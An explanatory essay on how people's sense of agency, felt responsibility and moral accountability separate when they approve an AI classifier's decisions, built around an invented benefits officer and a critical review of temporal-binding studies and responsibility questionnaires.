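# Sense of Agency, Felt Responsibility and Moral Accountability in AI-Assisted Decisions

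## Three questions about one AI-assisted decision

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system produces a classification, score or recommendation, and a person then makes or approves the final choice. Judges who set bail may see risk scores, radiologists may see scans with suspicious areas marked, and welfare officials may see lists of doubtful files. Some laws and policies include a human-in-the-loop rule, which requires someone to review or approve an AI system's decisions, or to be able to stop them. Psychologists study whether people in this position feel in control of what happens and responsible for it, while philosophers and lawyers ask whether anyone may hold them to account. The two groups use the same vocabulary for these different questions, which causes a good deal of confusion.

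A hypothetical case helps separate the three questions. A benefits officer reviews files that a classifier has marked as overpaid or correct, and signs each decision. The classifier is a program that sorts cases using patterns in past data. It marks one file as overpaid, the officer agrees and signs, and the claimant's payments stop. But the claimant had been receiving the right amount, and now loses money they were entitled to.

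The case raises three questions about the officer: whether they experienced the loss as their own doing, whether they feel responsible for it, and whether others can rightly hold them to account for it. By the end of the case, the reader will be able to measure the officer's experience of control and feeling of responsibility, calculate how much of the decision came from them, and judge whether they are accountable. The reader will also be able to tell which of these a human-in-the-loop rule depends on, and form a view on whether people ought to feel as responsible as they are.

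### The experience of control

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, concentrate on control over outside events, which matters most when people work through machines. When the officer presses a button, a signature appears on a screen, a payment stops, and some days later a claimant cannot pay the rent. The officer may vividly feel in control of the signature but feel no control over whether the claimant can pay the rent.

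*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) separates two levels within this experience. The feeling of agency is low-level and pre-reflective. The brain automatically registers, without using concepts, whether a movement or its effect came from oneself. The judgement of agency is the explicit belief "I caused that". It builds on the feeling but also draws on the surroundings, background beliefs and social norms. Researchers usually study the feeling through indirect measures such as temporal binding, and the judgement mostly by asking people to rate their control. Temporal binding, which many papers call intentional binding, is the tendency to judge the interval between an action and its effect as shorter than it was.

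Different theories suit the two levels. According to the comparator model, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict what the movement will look and feel like, then compares the prediction with what the senses deliver. It registers a match as self-caused and a mismatch as caused from outside. This might explain how the click feels to the officer, but Synofzik and colleagues point out that it cannot explain how people attribute an action to one person and not another. The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory is better suited to explaining that. He proposed that people infer their own agency, most strongly when their action was the only candidate cause, they had thought of it beforehand, and what happened matched the thought. Synofzik and colleagues think the brain combines both kinds of cue and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time.

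By Wegner's criteria, the officer's judgement of agency is weakly supported. The classifier is another possible cause, and the officer may have got the thought "overpaid" from the screen before reading any of the file. The payment did stop as they intended, which supports the judgement "I caused that". The feeling of agency that comes with the click can still be entirely normal.

There is little evidence on how closely the two levels move together, although the distinction between them is widely used. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review from 2018, cites only one experiment on their interplay, which found them dissociated. Synofzik and colleagues, however, cite a finding by Kühn and colleagues that an early brain response to a tone predicted whether people would later judge that they had caused it, so the judgement is probably not just constructed afterwards. A researcher who has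 measured one level should therefore not claim to have measured the other.

A person's sense of agency can also be mistaken. Synofzik and colleagues describe a "helping hands" experiment by Wegner's group in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands moved where their own would normally appear. Participants heard an instruction before each movement and felt a high degree of agency over the other person's movements. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports that electrical stimulation of the brain's supplementary motor areas during surgery can also produce movements that patients identify as their own. Although reports of control are good evidence of what a person experienced, they are much weaker evidence of who did what.

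### Answering for the outcome

Felt responsibility is a person's sense that they must answer for an outcome. Researchers measure it by self-report or by behaviour such as making amends. An officer who phones the claimant to apologise is showing it. It is easily confused with the judgement of agency, which is a belief about what caused an event rather than about what one owes because of it. Deborah Johnson, in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a driver who fails to stop at a stop sign because she has had a heart attack. If she crashes, she can correctly believe that she caused the crash and still feel that she has nothing to answer for, while another driver in her position might feel guilty for years.

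Someone is morally accountable for an outcome when others can rightly ask them to justify it and, where they deserve it, blame them. This does not depend on what the person feels or on whether anyone actually questions or blames them. An officer can be accountable even if nobody ever questions them, and criticism in the newspapers does not by itself make them accountable. The conditions for accountability concern control, knowledge and duty, and they take some work to specify.

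Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to answer for one's actions as more basic than blame. A responsible agent can answer the question "why did you do that?" with a justification, meaning good reasons for the act, or an excuse, meaning good reasons for being in the state that led to it. The reasons offered may turn out to be bad, but the answer is still of the right kind. The officer might say that the bank records showed a second income (a justification), or that two contradictory letters had left them understandably confused (an excuse). "People tend to go along with whatever the screen shows" is neither, because it describes what caused the officer to sign and not the officer's reasons for signing. A designer needs to know that people over-trust machines, but this doesn't answer a claimant who asks why the money stopped.

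*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes a finer distinction. In its terms, an outcome is attributable to a person who brought it about through voluntary agency, which makes it reasonable to ask for that person's reasons. The paper reserves "accountability" for someone who also fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care and so deserves blame. The wider sense of moral accountability covers both, and the officer's case requires both, because the claimant may rightly ask about the signature well before anyone knows whether the officer deserves blame.

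### Why "responsible" misleads

English uses the word "responsible" for most of this. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with a story, which Johnson quotes, about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He was responsible for the loss because his drinking caused it, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane. The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and civilly responsible for the loss of life and property.

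According to *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014), Hart attempted a full classification of responsibility only in the last of his eight essays on the subject. He settled on four senses. Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, and causal responsibility is having brought something about. Liability-responsibility is being open to punishment or to an order to pay. Capacity-responsibility is having the mental powers to understand and control one's conduct.

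"The officer was responsible" can therefore mean that reviewing the file was the officer's job, that the signature helped to cause the loss, or that the officer must now face a penalty. A manager, an auditor and the claimant's lawyer could each mean something different by the sentence at the same inquiry and believe that they agreed. Worse, an argument can change the meaning partway through. For example, someone might argue that procedure makes the officer responsible for each decision, that this decision was wrong, and that the officer is therefore responsible for the harm. This argument moves from an assigned task to blame without justifying the step. Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm and having a duty to prevent it may be necessary for blame but are never sufficient. To show how easily people make this move, they cite NHS England guidance that advises people who investigate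 patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame and liability.

Liability can also be vicarious. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person can be responsible in this way without any causal contribution, and the standard example is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong. If the claimant sues, the benefits office might have to pay even though none of its managers saw the file.

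In *Role Responsibility*, Cane (2016) argues that role-responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. If so, the officer's signature matters because the officer has the authority to decide, however little thought went into signing. That authority is very different from anything a psychologist could measure in the officer. None of Hart's senses of responsibility is a feeling, so the officer could hold the role, cause the loss and bear the liability without any experience of control.

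### The officer's share and the observers' verdict

People also confuse the officer's experience, feelings and accountability with two other things. One is the causal share, which is how much of a decision comes from the person and can't be predicted from the AI system's output. An officer who signs every "overpaid" mark has a causal share of zero, because anyone who knows the mark can predict the decision. An officer who reads the files and overturns some of the marks has a larger share, which can be calculated with a formula.

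The causal share comes in degrees, but causal responsibility, as Porter and colleagues define it, does not. They count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. An officer who rubber-stamps every file meets this definition, because no payment stops without a signature. The officer is therefore a cause of every stopped payment, even though they add nothing of their own to the decisions. Having a causal share of zero does not excuse the officer either. If their job was to check the files, they may have to justify contributing nothing of their own.

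The other is attributed responsibility, the responsibility that observers assign, rightly or wrongly, to a person or an AI system. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) examined it in AI-assisted bail decisions. Participants assigned tasks, authority, power and obligation more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned cause, blame, praise and liability similarly to both. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be morally responsible for anything, because it cannot choose to act differently. If they are right, participants were wrong to blame the AI systems. The bail study would still be good evidence of how people attribute responsibility, but a court or an ethicist could not use it to determine who was accountable.

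Observers can misjudge the officer's position too. A person is in a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Porter and colleagues compare the nearest human operator, who absorbs the shock of a wider failure, to the front of a car in a crash. The officer could easily end up in this position, because their name is on the decision and the people who trained the classifier and set the workload are out of sight. The opposite worry is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be accountable although nobody meets the conditions. Calling a case a crumple zone or a gap involves a judgment about who is accountable, so surveying whom people blame cannot establish that a case is either one.

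### Pulling the case apart

Small changes to the story leave the officer with only a sense of agency, only felt responsibility, or only accountability. Suppose the office's software stops payments based on the mark alone, and the "sign" button does nothing because of a fault nobody has noticed. The officer checks the file carefully, presses the button, sees "payment stopped" and has a sense of agency, mistakenly experiencing the stop as their own doing. They regard the rules as the ministry's business and don't feel responsible for what the rules lead to. They also aren't accountable for the loss, because they had no part in causing it.

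Now suppose the button works, but the officer is in hospital that week and a colleague signs instead. The officer, who has known the claimant for years, hears about the mistake on returning to work, lies awake over it and writes a letter of apology. The officer feels responsible, despite never having felt in control of the outcome, and even though nobody could rightly ask them to justify a decision they neither made nor knew about.

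A person can be accountable without having acted. Imagine that a mark takes effect after two days unless the officer objects. An officer with the time, the training and the duty to look leaves the queue unopened, and the payment stops. The officer didn't click anything, so has no movement to feel agency over, and sincerely says that the computer did it. The claimant can still rightly ask why nobody looked. On Gardner's account, a person may have to answer for not preventing something that they did nothing to start.

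### A hypothesis about agency and responsibility

In ordinary life the three usually occur together. Someone chooses to act, experiences the effect as theirs, concludes that they did it and acknowledges it. Courts assume much the same when they presume that adults act voluntarily. Psychologists often treat the sense of agency as the basis of responsibility, because it is natural to suppose that the experience of control comes first and felt responsibility grows out of it. If they are right, software that weakened the officer's experience of control would also make the officer less ready to answer for the result. Limerick and colleagues say that designers need to weigh computer assistance against the sense of agency with particular care in semi-automated systems where a human supervisor is responsible for failures.

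But this is a claim about cause and effect, and it could be false. The definition of felt responsibility doesn't include control, and the officer who apologises for a colleague's signature is unusual but not incoherent. If sense of agency and felt responsibility were linked by definition, any measure of agency would also measure felt responsibility, and no experiment could find one without the other.

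The hypothesis also leaves unclear whether it concerns the feeling of agency, here the officer's experience of the click, or the judgement of agency, which seems more plausible for an outcome as remote as a claimant's rent. The influence might also run the other way. Synofzik and colleagues allow social norms and background beliefs to shape the judgement of agency, and they think that how good or bad an outcome is can affect both the feeling and the judgement. An officer who already believes they must answer for the loss might conclude, partly for that reason, that they caused it. A correlation between ratings of control and ratings of responsibility would be consistent with influence in either direction.

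Even a strong causal link would only connect one experience to another. The officer who never opened the queue still has to answer the claimant's question, even if they truthfully report that they felt nothing.

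## Measuring the sense of agency

Testing whether felt responsibility arises from the sense of agency requires a measure of agency that does not also measure responsibility. The usual candidates are control ratings and temporal binding. Many researchers have explained temporal binding with the comparator model.

### From prediction to mismatch

When the officer presses the "sign" key, the brain uses its copy of the motor command to predict the resistance of the key, the click, and the word "signed" appearing almost at once. It then compares this prediction with the observed effect. If "signed" appears when expected, there is almost no mismatch and the officer has an ordinary feeling of agency. If the screen freezes for half a second first, or shows "referred to supervisor", the mismatch is larger and the feeling is weaker. Experimenters have weakened this feeling by delaying the movement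 of a virtual hand, or the tone that follows a button press.

This comparison takes place after the action. Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, note that more recent versions of the theory also give a role to the processes that select an action beforehand. This matters for AI assistance because an officer who copies the classifier's mark and one who has read the whole file press the same key and see the same word, so the comparison alone gives both the same feeling of agency. If the classifier weakens that feeling, it probably does so earlier, while the officer is choosing what to do.

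### The clock, the interval and the rating

The oldest binding procedure uses the Libet clock, named after the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. Participants watch a hand rotate around a clock face and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In baseline trials, the press or the tone occurs alone. In the other trials, the press produces the tone, usually after 250 milliseconds (ms). The researcher then calculates how far the reported time of each event has shifted from its baseline. If a participant places a lone key press 10 ms too early, but places it 5 ms too late when a tone follows, the reported press has shifted 15 ms towards the tone, which is called action binding. If the reported tone has also shifted 45 ms towards the press (outcome binding), the total is 60 ms.

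Patrick Haggard and two colleagues introduced the measure in 2002 with a study that Hoerl and colleagues describe in detail. When participants pressed the button voluntarily, they perceived the press and the tone as closer together in time. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the hand twitch, they perceived the twitch and the tone as further apart. A sham pulse that only clicked produced no shift. Haggard's group took the contrast as a sign that binding is specific to voluntary action.

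Interval estimation is simpler. Participants judge the whole gap between the press and its effect, either by giving a number of milliseconds or by holding down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. Experimenters vary the delay, partly to check that people are doing the task. Researchers usually exclude participants whose estimates do not increase with the delay, because they are probably guessing.

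For control ratings, participants mark a scale from no control to full control after some of the trials. The wording needs care. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, asked participants how much they "did feel responsible" for a colour change, and treated the answers as agency ratings. This wording is harmless when the outcome is a yellow picture on a screen. But if the benefits officer were asked the same question about a stopped payment, it would mix having caused the outcome with having to answer for it.

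Ratings also have known biases. Hoerl and colleagues cite evidence that people claim more agency over pleasant outcomes and report more control after they have succeeded. These biases are the main argument for measuring binding in addition to ratings. An officer who wants to look conscientious knows which answer to give on a control scale, but has no reason to report a shorter interval. The argument only works if binding tracks agency, and agreement between the two measures is poor evidence for that because, according to the same review, they correlate in some studies but not in others.

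### Seventy milliseconds, and where they come from

In an invented example, a participant presses a key, hears a tone 400 ms later, and judges the gap to be 310 ms. On other trials, a light comes on by itself, the tone follows 400 ms later, and the participant judges that gap to be 380 ms.

Binding = judged interval in the baseline − judged interval after one's own action = 380 − 310 = 70 ms

The subtraction matters because people misjudge short intervals even when they haven't acted. This participant underestimated the gap after the key press by 90 ms, but also underestimated the gap after the light by 20 ms, which has nothing to do with acting. The remaining 70 ms are due to one or more of the many differences between the two kinds of trial. In the table, the key press judgement stays at 310 ms and only the baseline changes.

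| Baseline before the tone | Judged interval | Binding | What the baseline lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light comes on by itself | 380 ms | 70 ms | Intention, movement, the feel of the key |
| The experimenter pushes the participant's finger onto the key | 325 ms | 15 ms | Intention and the motor command |
| The participant presses the key, but the tone seems to come regardless | 305 ms | −5 ms | The impression of having caused the tone |

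The participant's experience of pressing the key is the same in every row. With identical data for the action itself, one researcher could report substantial binding and another none, depending on the baseline. Much of the interval literature uses only the first baseline, which is the least informative about agency.

### Does binding measure agency at all?

Early findings weakened the link between binding and the comparator model. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was no stronger when participants could predict which tone their press would produce. If binding came from predicting the effect of a movement, a more exact prediction should have strengthened it. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, point out that binding also occurs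 at delays of more than a second, well beyond the range in which motor prediction is thought to work. Researchers therefore cannot defend binding as a measure of agency by appealing to the comparator model, though neither result shows that binding is unrelated to agency.

A rival explanation is that people judge any cause and its effect to be closer together in time, whether or not they produced the effect themselves. Hoerl and colleagues apply this to the original clock study. People know that buttons make things happen, but they have no reason to think that a twitching hand makes a tone sound. So the conditions differed in how plausible the causal link was as well as in whether the movement was voluntary.

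Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to test whether binding requires intentional action. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recording of their own hand movement press it, or saw the button go down by itself, as described by Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), who later repeated the experiment in *Intentional binding*. Judged intervals did not differ between the real press and the recorded one, and both were shorter than when the button moved by itself. This shortening was concentrated at the longest delay, 800 ms, and almost absent at 200 ms. In a follow-up, participants reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. These results suggest that people can feel less in control and still show just as much binding.

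Wiesing and Zimmermann did not replicate this finding in three experiments with 26 people each. In all three, participants judged the interval to be shorter after their own press than after the recorded hand's, by 64, 36 and 32 ms. The third experiment followed the original closely, including recordings of each participant's own movements. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that the original result came from people's tendency to give middling answers when unsure of a duration, but they could not test this properly because their attempt to reduce that tendency failed. Their remaining guess is that the older hand-tracking equipment was imprecise. They conclude that intention does drive binding.

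The design cannot establish that conclusion. Participants' hands moved in the active condition but stayed still while they watched the recording, so the sensation of moving alone could explain the difference. Separating the effects of movement and intention requires a condition in which the hand moves without the participant intending to move it.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues compared three conditions in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). In the active condition, participants pressed a key when they liked. In the passive condition, a gloved experimenter pushed the participant's finger down. In the external condition, participants only heard or saw a first event. In all three, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event, which made passive presses about as predictable as active ones. Earlier studies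 had mostly left passive movements unpredictable, and predictability affects the perception of time. The delays were 150, 450 and 750 ms, and the analysis of each of the two experiments included 43 participants.

When the effect was a tone, the mean judged intervals were 287 ms after an active press, 303 ms after a passive one and 336 ms after an external event. When the effect was a light bulb turning on, they were 245, 238 and 274 ms, in the same order. The team assessed these differences with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference. They counted values above 3 as substantial evidence for a difference and values below one third as substantial evidence against one. Comparing active with passive movement gave a Bayes factor of 0.82 for the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 for the light, which is substantial evidence against a difference.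 Comparing active movement with the external event gave about 61 for the tone and 3.3 for the light, both substantial evidence for a difference. Binding therefore occurred, but voluntary movement did not detectably increase it.

The tone experiment is the weaker of the two. Kong and colleagues enlarged the sample after the first 24 participants showed no difference, and a technical error affected the timing of the external condition for 12 participants. Without those 12, the Bayes factor for intentional binding fell to 0.22, which counts as evidence against it. Most binding studies use tones, though, so a small effect of intention in the standard task remains possible. Kong and colleagues think it would be much weaker than people had assumed.

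Gutzeit and colleagues, at the University of Würzburg, kept the voluntary key press in both conditions and varied only whether it seemed to have an effect. Participants saw four small pictures, two white and two that kept changing colour at random. In the agency condition, they pressed a key for one of the white pictures, and it turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 ms later. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. The first experiment, with 40 people, compared this with a baseline in which a picture appeared and turned yellow without any key press. Participants underestimated the delay by 149 ms after their own press and by 79 ms in the baseline. The difference is 70 ms of binding, the same as in the invented example.

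The second experiment, with another 40 people, used a different baseline. Participants pressed a key for one of the pictures that were already changing colour, and it changed one last time, as it seemed it would have done anyway. Agency ratings averaged 79% for the white pictures and 26% for the others, so the manipulation had a large effect on what people believed. They underestimated the interval by 131 ms for the white pictures and 143 ms for the others. The earlier 70 ms difference had disappeared, and the small remaining difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The data favoured no difference over the modest effect expected from earlier interval studies by about seven to one.

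Participants may have kept some sense of control, and the binding that goes with it, because the key press did trigger the last colour change and the 26% rating was above zero. Gutzeit and colleagues looked separately at the ten people who gave the baseline the lowest ratings and again found no difference in binding, though with so few people the evidence was weak. For residual control to explain these results, the feeling of agency would have to stay entirely intact while the judgement of agency collapsed. The distinction between the two levels makes that conceivable, but anyone who relies on it can no longer use ratings to show that binding tracks agency, and it is not obvious what else would show it.

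### The case for a contribution from agency

Hoerl and colleagues set out the most natural defence of the measure, which they call a two mechanisms account. On this account, believing that one event caused another shortens the judged interval between them, and a sense of agency shortens it further when the cause is one's own voluntary action. This would explain why binding occurs when people merely watch, and why studies have typically found more of it when people act. A researcher could then measure the sense of agency as the binding that remains after subtracting a well-matched causal baseline.

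They themselves prefer a simpler account in which causal belief alone explains binding. On this view, agency affects binding indirectly, because people who are actively involved in producing an event are more confident that it caused what followed. In support, they cite a finding that binding shrinks or disappears when participants cause a tone but believe that another person caused it.

The evidence fits neither account neatly. The two mechanisms account predicts more binding for active than for passive movement, but the light-bulb experiment contradicts this. The causal account predicts that binding should fall when people stop believing that their press caused the effect, but it did not fall in the second Würzburg experiment. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people group a press and the colour change after it as parts of one episode, with or without a causal link. Attention may also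 be involved. In *Distracted to a fault*, Schwarz and Weller (2022) added an irrelevant colour change to the hand of the Libet clock, and judged times shifted towards it. The shift was large enough to reverse the binding effect when the colour change came before the key press or after the tone.

Agency may well contribute to binding, but the contribution appears to be small. A binding score can measure the size of that contribution only if the baseline also includes the movement, the predictability and the causal link. Most of the binding measured against an observed-event baseline has explanations other than agency.

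### Individuals and methods that disagree

Binding is also an average effect that many people do not show. *Intentional binding: an unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports a clock study of 35 people in which the group showed the usual shifts, but 20 individuals had a mean shift in the opposite direction for either the action or the outcome. In a reanalysis of a public dataset, the same was true of 19 of 20 people in some conditions. Another abstract of the work gives lower counts, 15 of 35 and 11 of 20, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some reversals are expected from noise alone, particularly because each person had two chances to show one. Even so, an employer could not use a binding score to tell whether a particular officer feels in control.

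Binding results can also depend on the method used. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 finding that binding measured with the clock does not correlate with binding measured by interval estimation, which suggests that the two tasks may measure different processes. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, compared two versions of the interval task online, with seven delays from 200 to 2,600 ms. Some participants typed an estimate in milliseconds, while others reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice. Within each method, one group produced the effect and another only observed it. The difference between acting and observing depended on the method at five of the seven delays. The groups' typed estimates differed at delays of 1,000 to 1,800 ms, while their reproductions differed only at 200 ms.

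These differences were the reverse of the usual finding, as people who acted judged the intervals to be longer. Silver and colleagues attribute this to their observation condition. The button on the screen went down in a single frame, so the start of the interval was unmistakable, whereas people who pressed a key themselves might have counted from when they decided or began to move. The study also excluded about a third of the 210 people recruited. It is therefore a poor test of whether binding exists, but a much better test of whether the two methods are interchangeable, since both used the same flawed condition and produced different results.

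### What a binding result can establish about the officer

Suppose a researcher has officers sign some files with the classifier's mark on the screen and others without it. A confirmation appears after each signature, and the officers estimate the delay between the two. When the delay is 400 ms, their estimates average 310 ms without the mark and 340 ms with it, so binding is 30 ms weaker when the mark is shown. Because the officers press the key themselves in both conditions, the comparison avoids the worst fault of the observed-event baseline.

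The result shows that officers judged the gap differently when they had the mark, but not yet that they felt less in control. A red "overpaid" mark attracts attention, and the clock experiment with the irrelevant colour change shows that attention alone can shift judged times. The mark may also change how much work the file takes, or how soon and how predictably the officer presses the key. Officers may also have come to believe that the classifier triggers the confirmation. If Hoerl and colleagues are right about causal belief, that alone could weaken binding, and the supposedly low-level measure would then reflect something much closer to a judgement.

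A few controls would rule out most of this. Files without advice should carry a neutral label of the same size and colour, shown at the same moment. The confirmation and the mix of delays should be the same with and without advice, and the researcher should record the time of each key press and compare files of similar difficulty. A claim specifically about intention also needs passive presses that the officer can anticipate. Asking officers to rate their control on a sample of trials, without using the word "responsible", would show whether the judgement of agency changed as well. Because the methods diverge so much, it would be sensible to repeat the study with a second method before redesigning any software. Experiments that replace the classifier with a more active AI partner need the same controls, and the conditions are harder to match if the partner sometimes acts by itself.

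With the controls in place, weaker binding together with lower ratings would be reasonable evidence that the classifier's advice reduces the sense of agency over signing. Weaker binding with unchanged ratings would be hard to interpret, because it might reflect either a change in the feeling of agency that did not affect the judgement of it or an overlooked confound.

Either way, the result would concern the signature and the confirmation on the screen. Most binding tasks use delays of under a second, and even Silver and colleagues stopped at 2.6 seconds. A payment that stops three days after the officer signs involves a delay about a million times longer than the 250 ms of the standard clock task. An officer can't reproduce that delay by holding down a key. The comparator model doesn't apply either, because when the effect happens in someone else's bank account, the officer perceives no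 outcome to compare with a prediction. To learn whether officers experience the loss of the payment as their own doing, researchers have to ask them, preferably after they have found out what happened to the claimant.

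## Measuring felt responsibility

Researchers usually measure felt responsibility with a single question, such as "How responsible do you feel for what happened?" Suppose a researcher asks the benefits officer this just after the officer learns that the claimant was entitled to the money. The officer might take the question to mean how much control they had, how much of the decision was their own, whether checking the file was their job, how guilty they feel, or how much blame they expect. These are all ordinary uses of "responsible", and a rating doesn't show which one the officer had in mind.

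*Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs*, a conference abstract by Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants chose between two pie charts or received one without a choice. Each coloured slice stood for a possible outcome, and a larger slice made that outcome more likely. The team varied how much choice people had and how predictable the outcome was, then asked for ratings of control, predictability and responsibility. The three ratings correlated only moderately. Responsibility ratings varied the most and depended the least on the features of the task. People may have understood "responsible" in different ways, although careless answers would produce much the same pattern.

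### Separate questions for the officer

The questions below separate the possible meanings. Officers answer each one on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The scores are for two invented officers, Dana and Tom, who each signed a wrong decision.

| Meaning | Question | Dana | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | How responsible do you feel for this claimant losing the money? | 70 | 70 |
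| Control | How much control did you feel over whether the payments stopped? | 85 | 20 |
| Contribution | How much of the decision came from your own reading of the file? | 90 | 5 |
| Duty | How far was it your job to make sure the decision was right? | 60 | 90 |
| Guilt | How guilty do you feel about what happened? | 25 | 60 |
| Expected blame | How much do you expect other people to blame you? | 10 | 85 |
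| Answering for it | How far do you feel that you personally owe the claimant an explanation? | 75 | 30 |

Dana spent half an hour on the file, found what looked like a second income, and would have stopped the payments without the classifier. Tom signed within seconds of seeing the mark, and his manager has since announced an audit. Both answer 70, but Dana is thinking mainly of her own reasoning and Tom of the audit. Their answers differ widely on the question about owing an explanation. Only that question measures felt responsibility itself, the sense that an outcome is one's own to answer for.

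The difference matters when the office changes how it works. If the manager cancels the audit, Tom's overall score will probably fall and Dana's will hardly move. If the office also gives officers more time for each file, Tom's control and contribution may rise as his fear of blame falls, leaving his overall score at 70. A researcher who asked only the overall question would conclude that the changes had no effect on him.

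The overall question should come first, because the specific ones suggest to officers what they ought to count. The specific questions can follow in random order. The contribution score records what officers believe about their part in the decision, which may differ from their causal share. The questions would also need a trial run, because if two of the scores almost always rise and fall together, officers are probably not distinguishing between those questions.

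### When to ask, and in front of whom

People's ratings of their own responsibility change once they know the outcome. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) asked 40 people to choose between gambles and rate how responsible they felt for the result, from "not at all" to "very much", either just before or just after seeing it. Half of the results were wins, whatever people chose. When participants had chosen alone, their ratings were 0.16 standard deviations higher after a win than before the result, and 0.12 lower after a failure to win. They were claiming credit for luck after a win, but they may have done so sincerely, because they believed that some gambles were better than others and could take a win as evidence of a good choice.

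Participants took more credit for a win when a partner or group had settled on the gamble that the participant wanted. Their ratings rose more after a win than when they had chosen alone, and did not fall after a failure. El Zein and colleagues had expected people to use the group to avoid blame, but found no sign that they did.

An officer who gives a rating after a good outcome may therefore overstate their responsibility. After a bad outcome, it is harder to predict whether they will overstate or understate it. Failing to win a small bonus hurts nobody, but an officer may feel guilty about a claimant who cannot pay the rent, and guilt could raise the rating. Measuring binding would not avoid the problem, since *It's Not My Fault* (Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2012) reports that monetary gains and losses also alter binding after the fact.

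Asking officers before the outcome is known removes this bias, but they have nothing to answer for yet, so they will mostly rate their duty or their confidence in the decision. Asking only after a mistake has come to light may skew the sample, because the office learns of many mistakes through appeals, and the claimants who appeal may not be typical. The safest plan is to ask about some files before the outcome and others after it, choosing them at random and including decisions that turned out well.

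People care more about blame and praise when a superior is in the room. An officer who fears discipline may play down their responsibility, while one whose manager admires people for owning up may exaggerate it. Private, anonymous answers remove both incentives, but they also let people say they feel responsible without facing any consequences.

Superiors can change how responsible people feel, as well as how responsible they say they feel. *Only giving orders?*, an experimental study of commands, notes that people under military command are expected to obey unconditionally and that their responsibility is not assessed in the usual way. An officer whose manager has told them to follow the marks may sincerely feel less responsible, and would say so even in private. A researcher can give two groups of officers the same instruction and let only one group answer privately, to find out how much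 of a low rating is meant to satisfy the manager.

### Ratings or behaviour

Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating because it takes more effort or money, but it has other causes besides felt responsibility. An officer may apologise out of good manners, or not apologise because the office's lawyers advised against it. How much compensation they give depends on how much money they have and how much they pity the claimant, and people can give generously to a stranger without feeling responsible for what happened.

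Researchers can easily record whether an officer checks the next file more carefully, without asking the officer anything, but news of a mistake also makes people trust the classifier less. Suppose officers normally spend 3 minutes on a marked file. They spend 5 minutes on the next one after hearing that a colleague wrongly signed a file, and 6.5 minutes after hearing that they did so themselves. The 2 extra minutes after a colleague's mistake probably reflect lower trust in the mark, and only the further 1.5 minutes are due to the mistake being their own. Even those may come from fear of blame unless the officers know that managers can't see the times. Researchers can make the same comparison for compensation by offering officers the chance to help both their own claimant and a colleague's.

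Ratings can also predict behavior poorly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving vehicles in which respondents generally said that they accepted responsibility when operating one. Those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take over, and respondents' sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control in an emergency. Intentions are also self-reports, so the research does not show how these respondents would drive, but it gives employers little reason to treat "I accept responsibility" as a sign of vigilance.

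### Does felt responsibility come from the sense of agency?

In *Action, agency and responsibility* (2013), the neuroscientist Chris Frith proposes that being vividly aware of control gives people a sense of responsibility. He traces these feelings to binding and to counterfactual reasoning (thinking about how things might have gone otherwise).

A direct test would weaken an officer's experience of control without changing their duties or their influence on the decision. For example, the software could delay the "signed" message by half a second on randomly chosen files, and officers could later rate how far they owe each claimant an explanation. If the delay reduced both their sense of agency and those ratings, that would be evidence for Frith's proposal.

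Other evidence is less direct. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions on intergroup dishonesty* cites two studies for the claim that a stronger sense of agency typically goes with greater personal and moral responsibility for harmful actions. In one of them, *Experience of agency and sense of responsibility* (Moretto, Walsh and Haggard, 2011), participants made simple hand movements in scenarios with unpredictable moral or economic consequences. The perceived time of the effect shifted further back towards the action in the moral scenarios than in the economic ones, and further when the consequence was severely negative than when it was moderately so.

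Moretto and colleagues experimentally varied the consequences, so their study is evidence that the moral weight of an outcome affects binding. Frith's proposal requires a different effect, that of agency on felt responsibility. Moretto and colleagues suggest that tight binding may be "a low-level phenomenal marker of the sense of responsibility". Confirming that would require showing that binding and felt responsibility rise together, but the difference they report is in binding. Attention could also explain this difference, since a moral consequence may attract more of it than an economic one.

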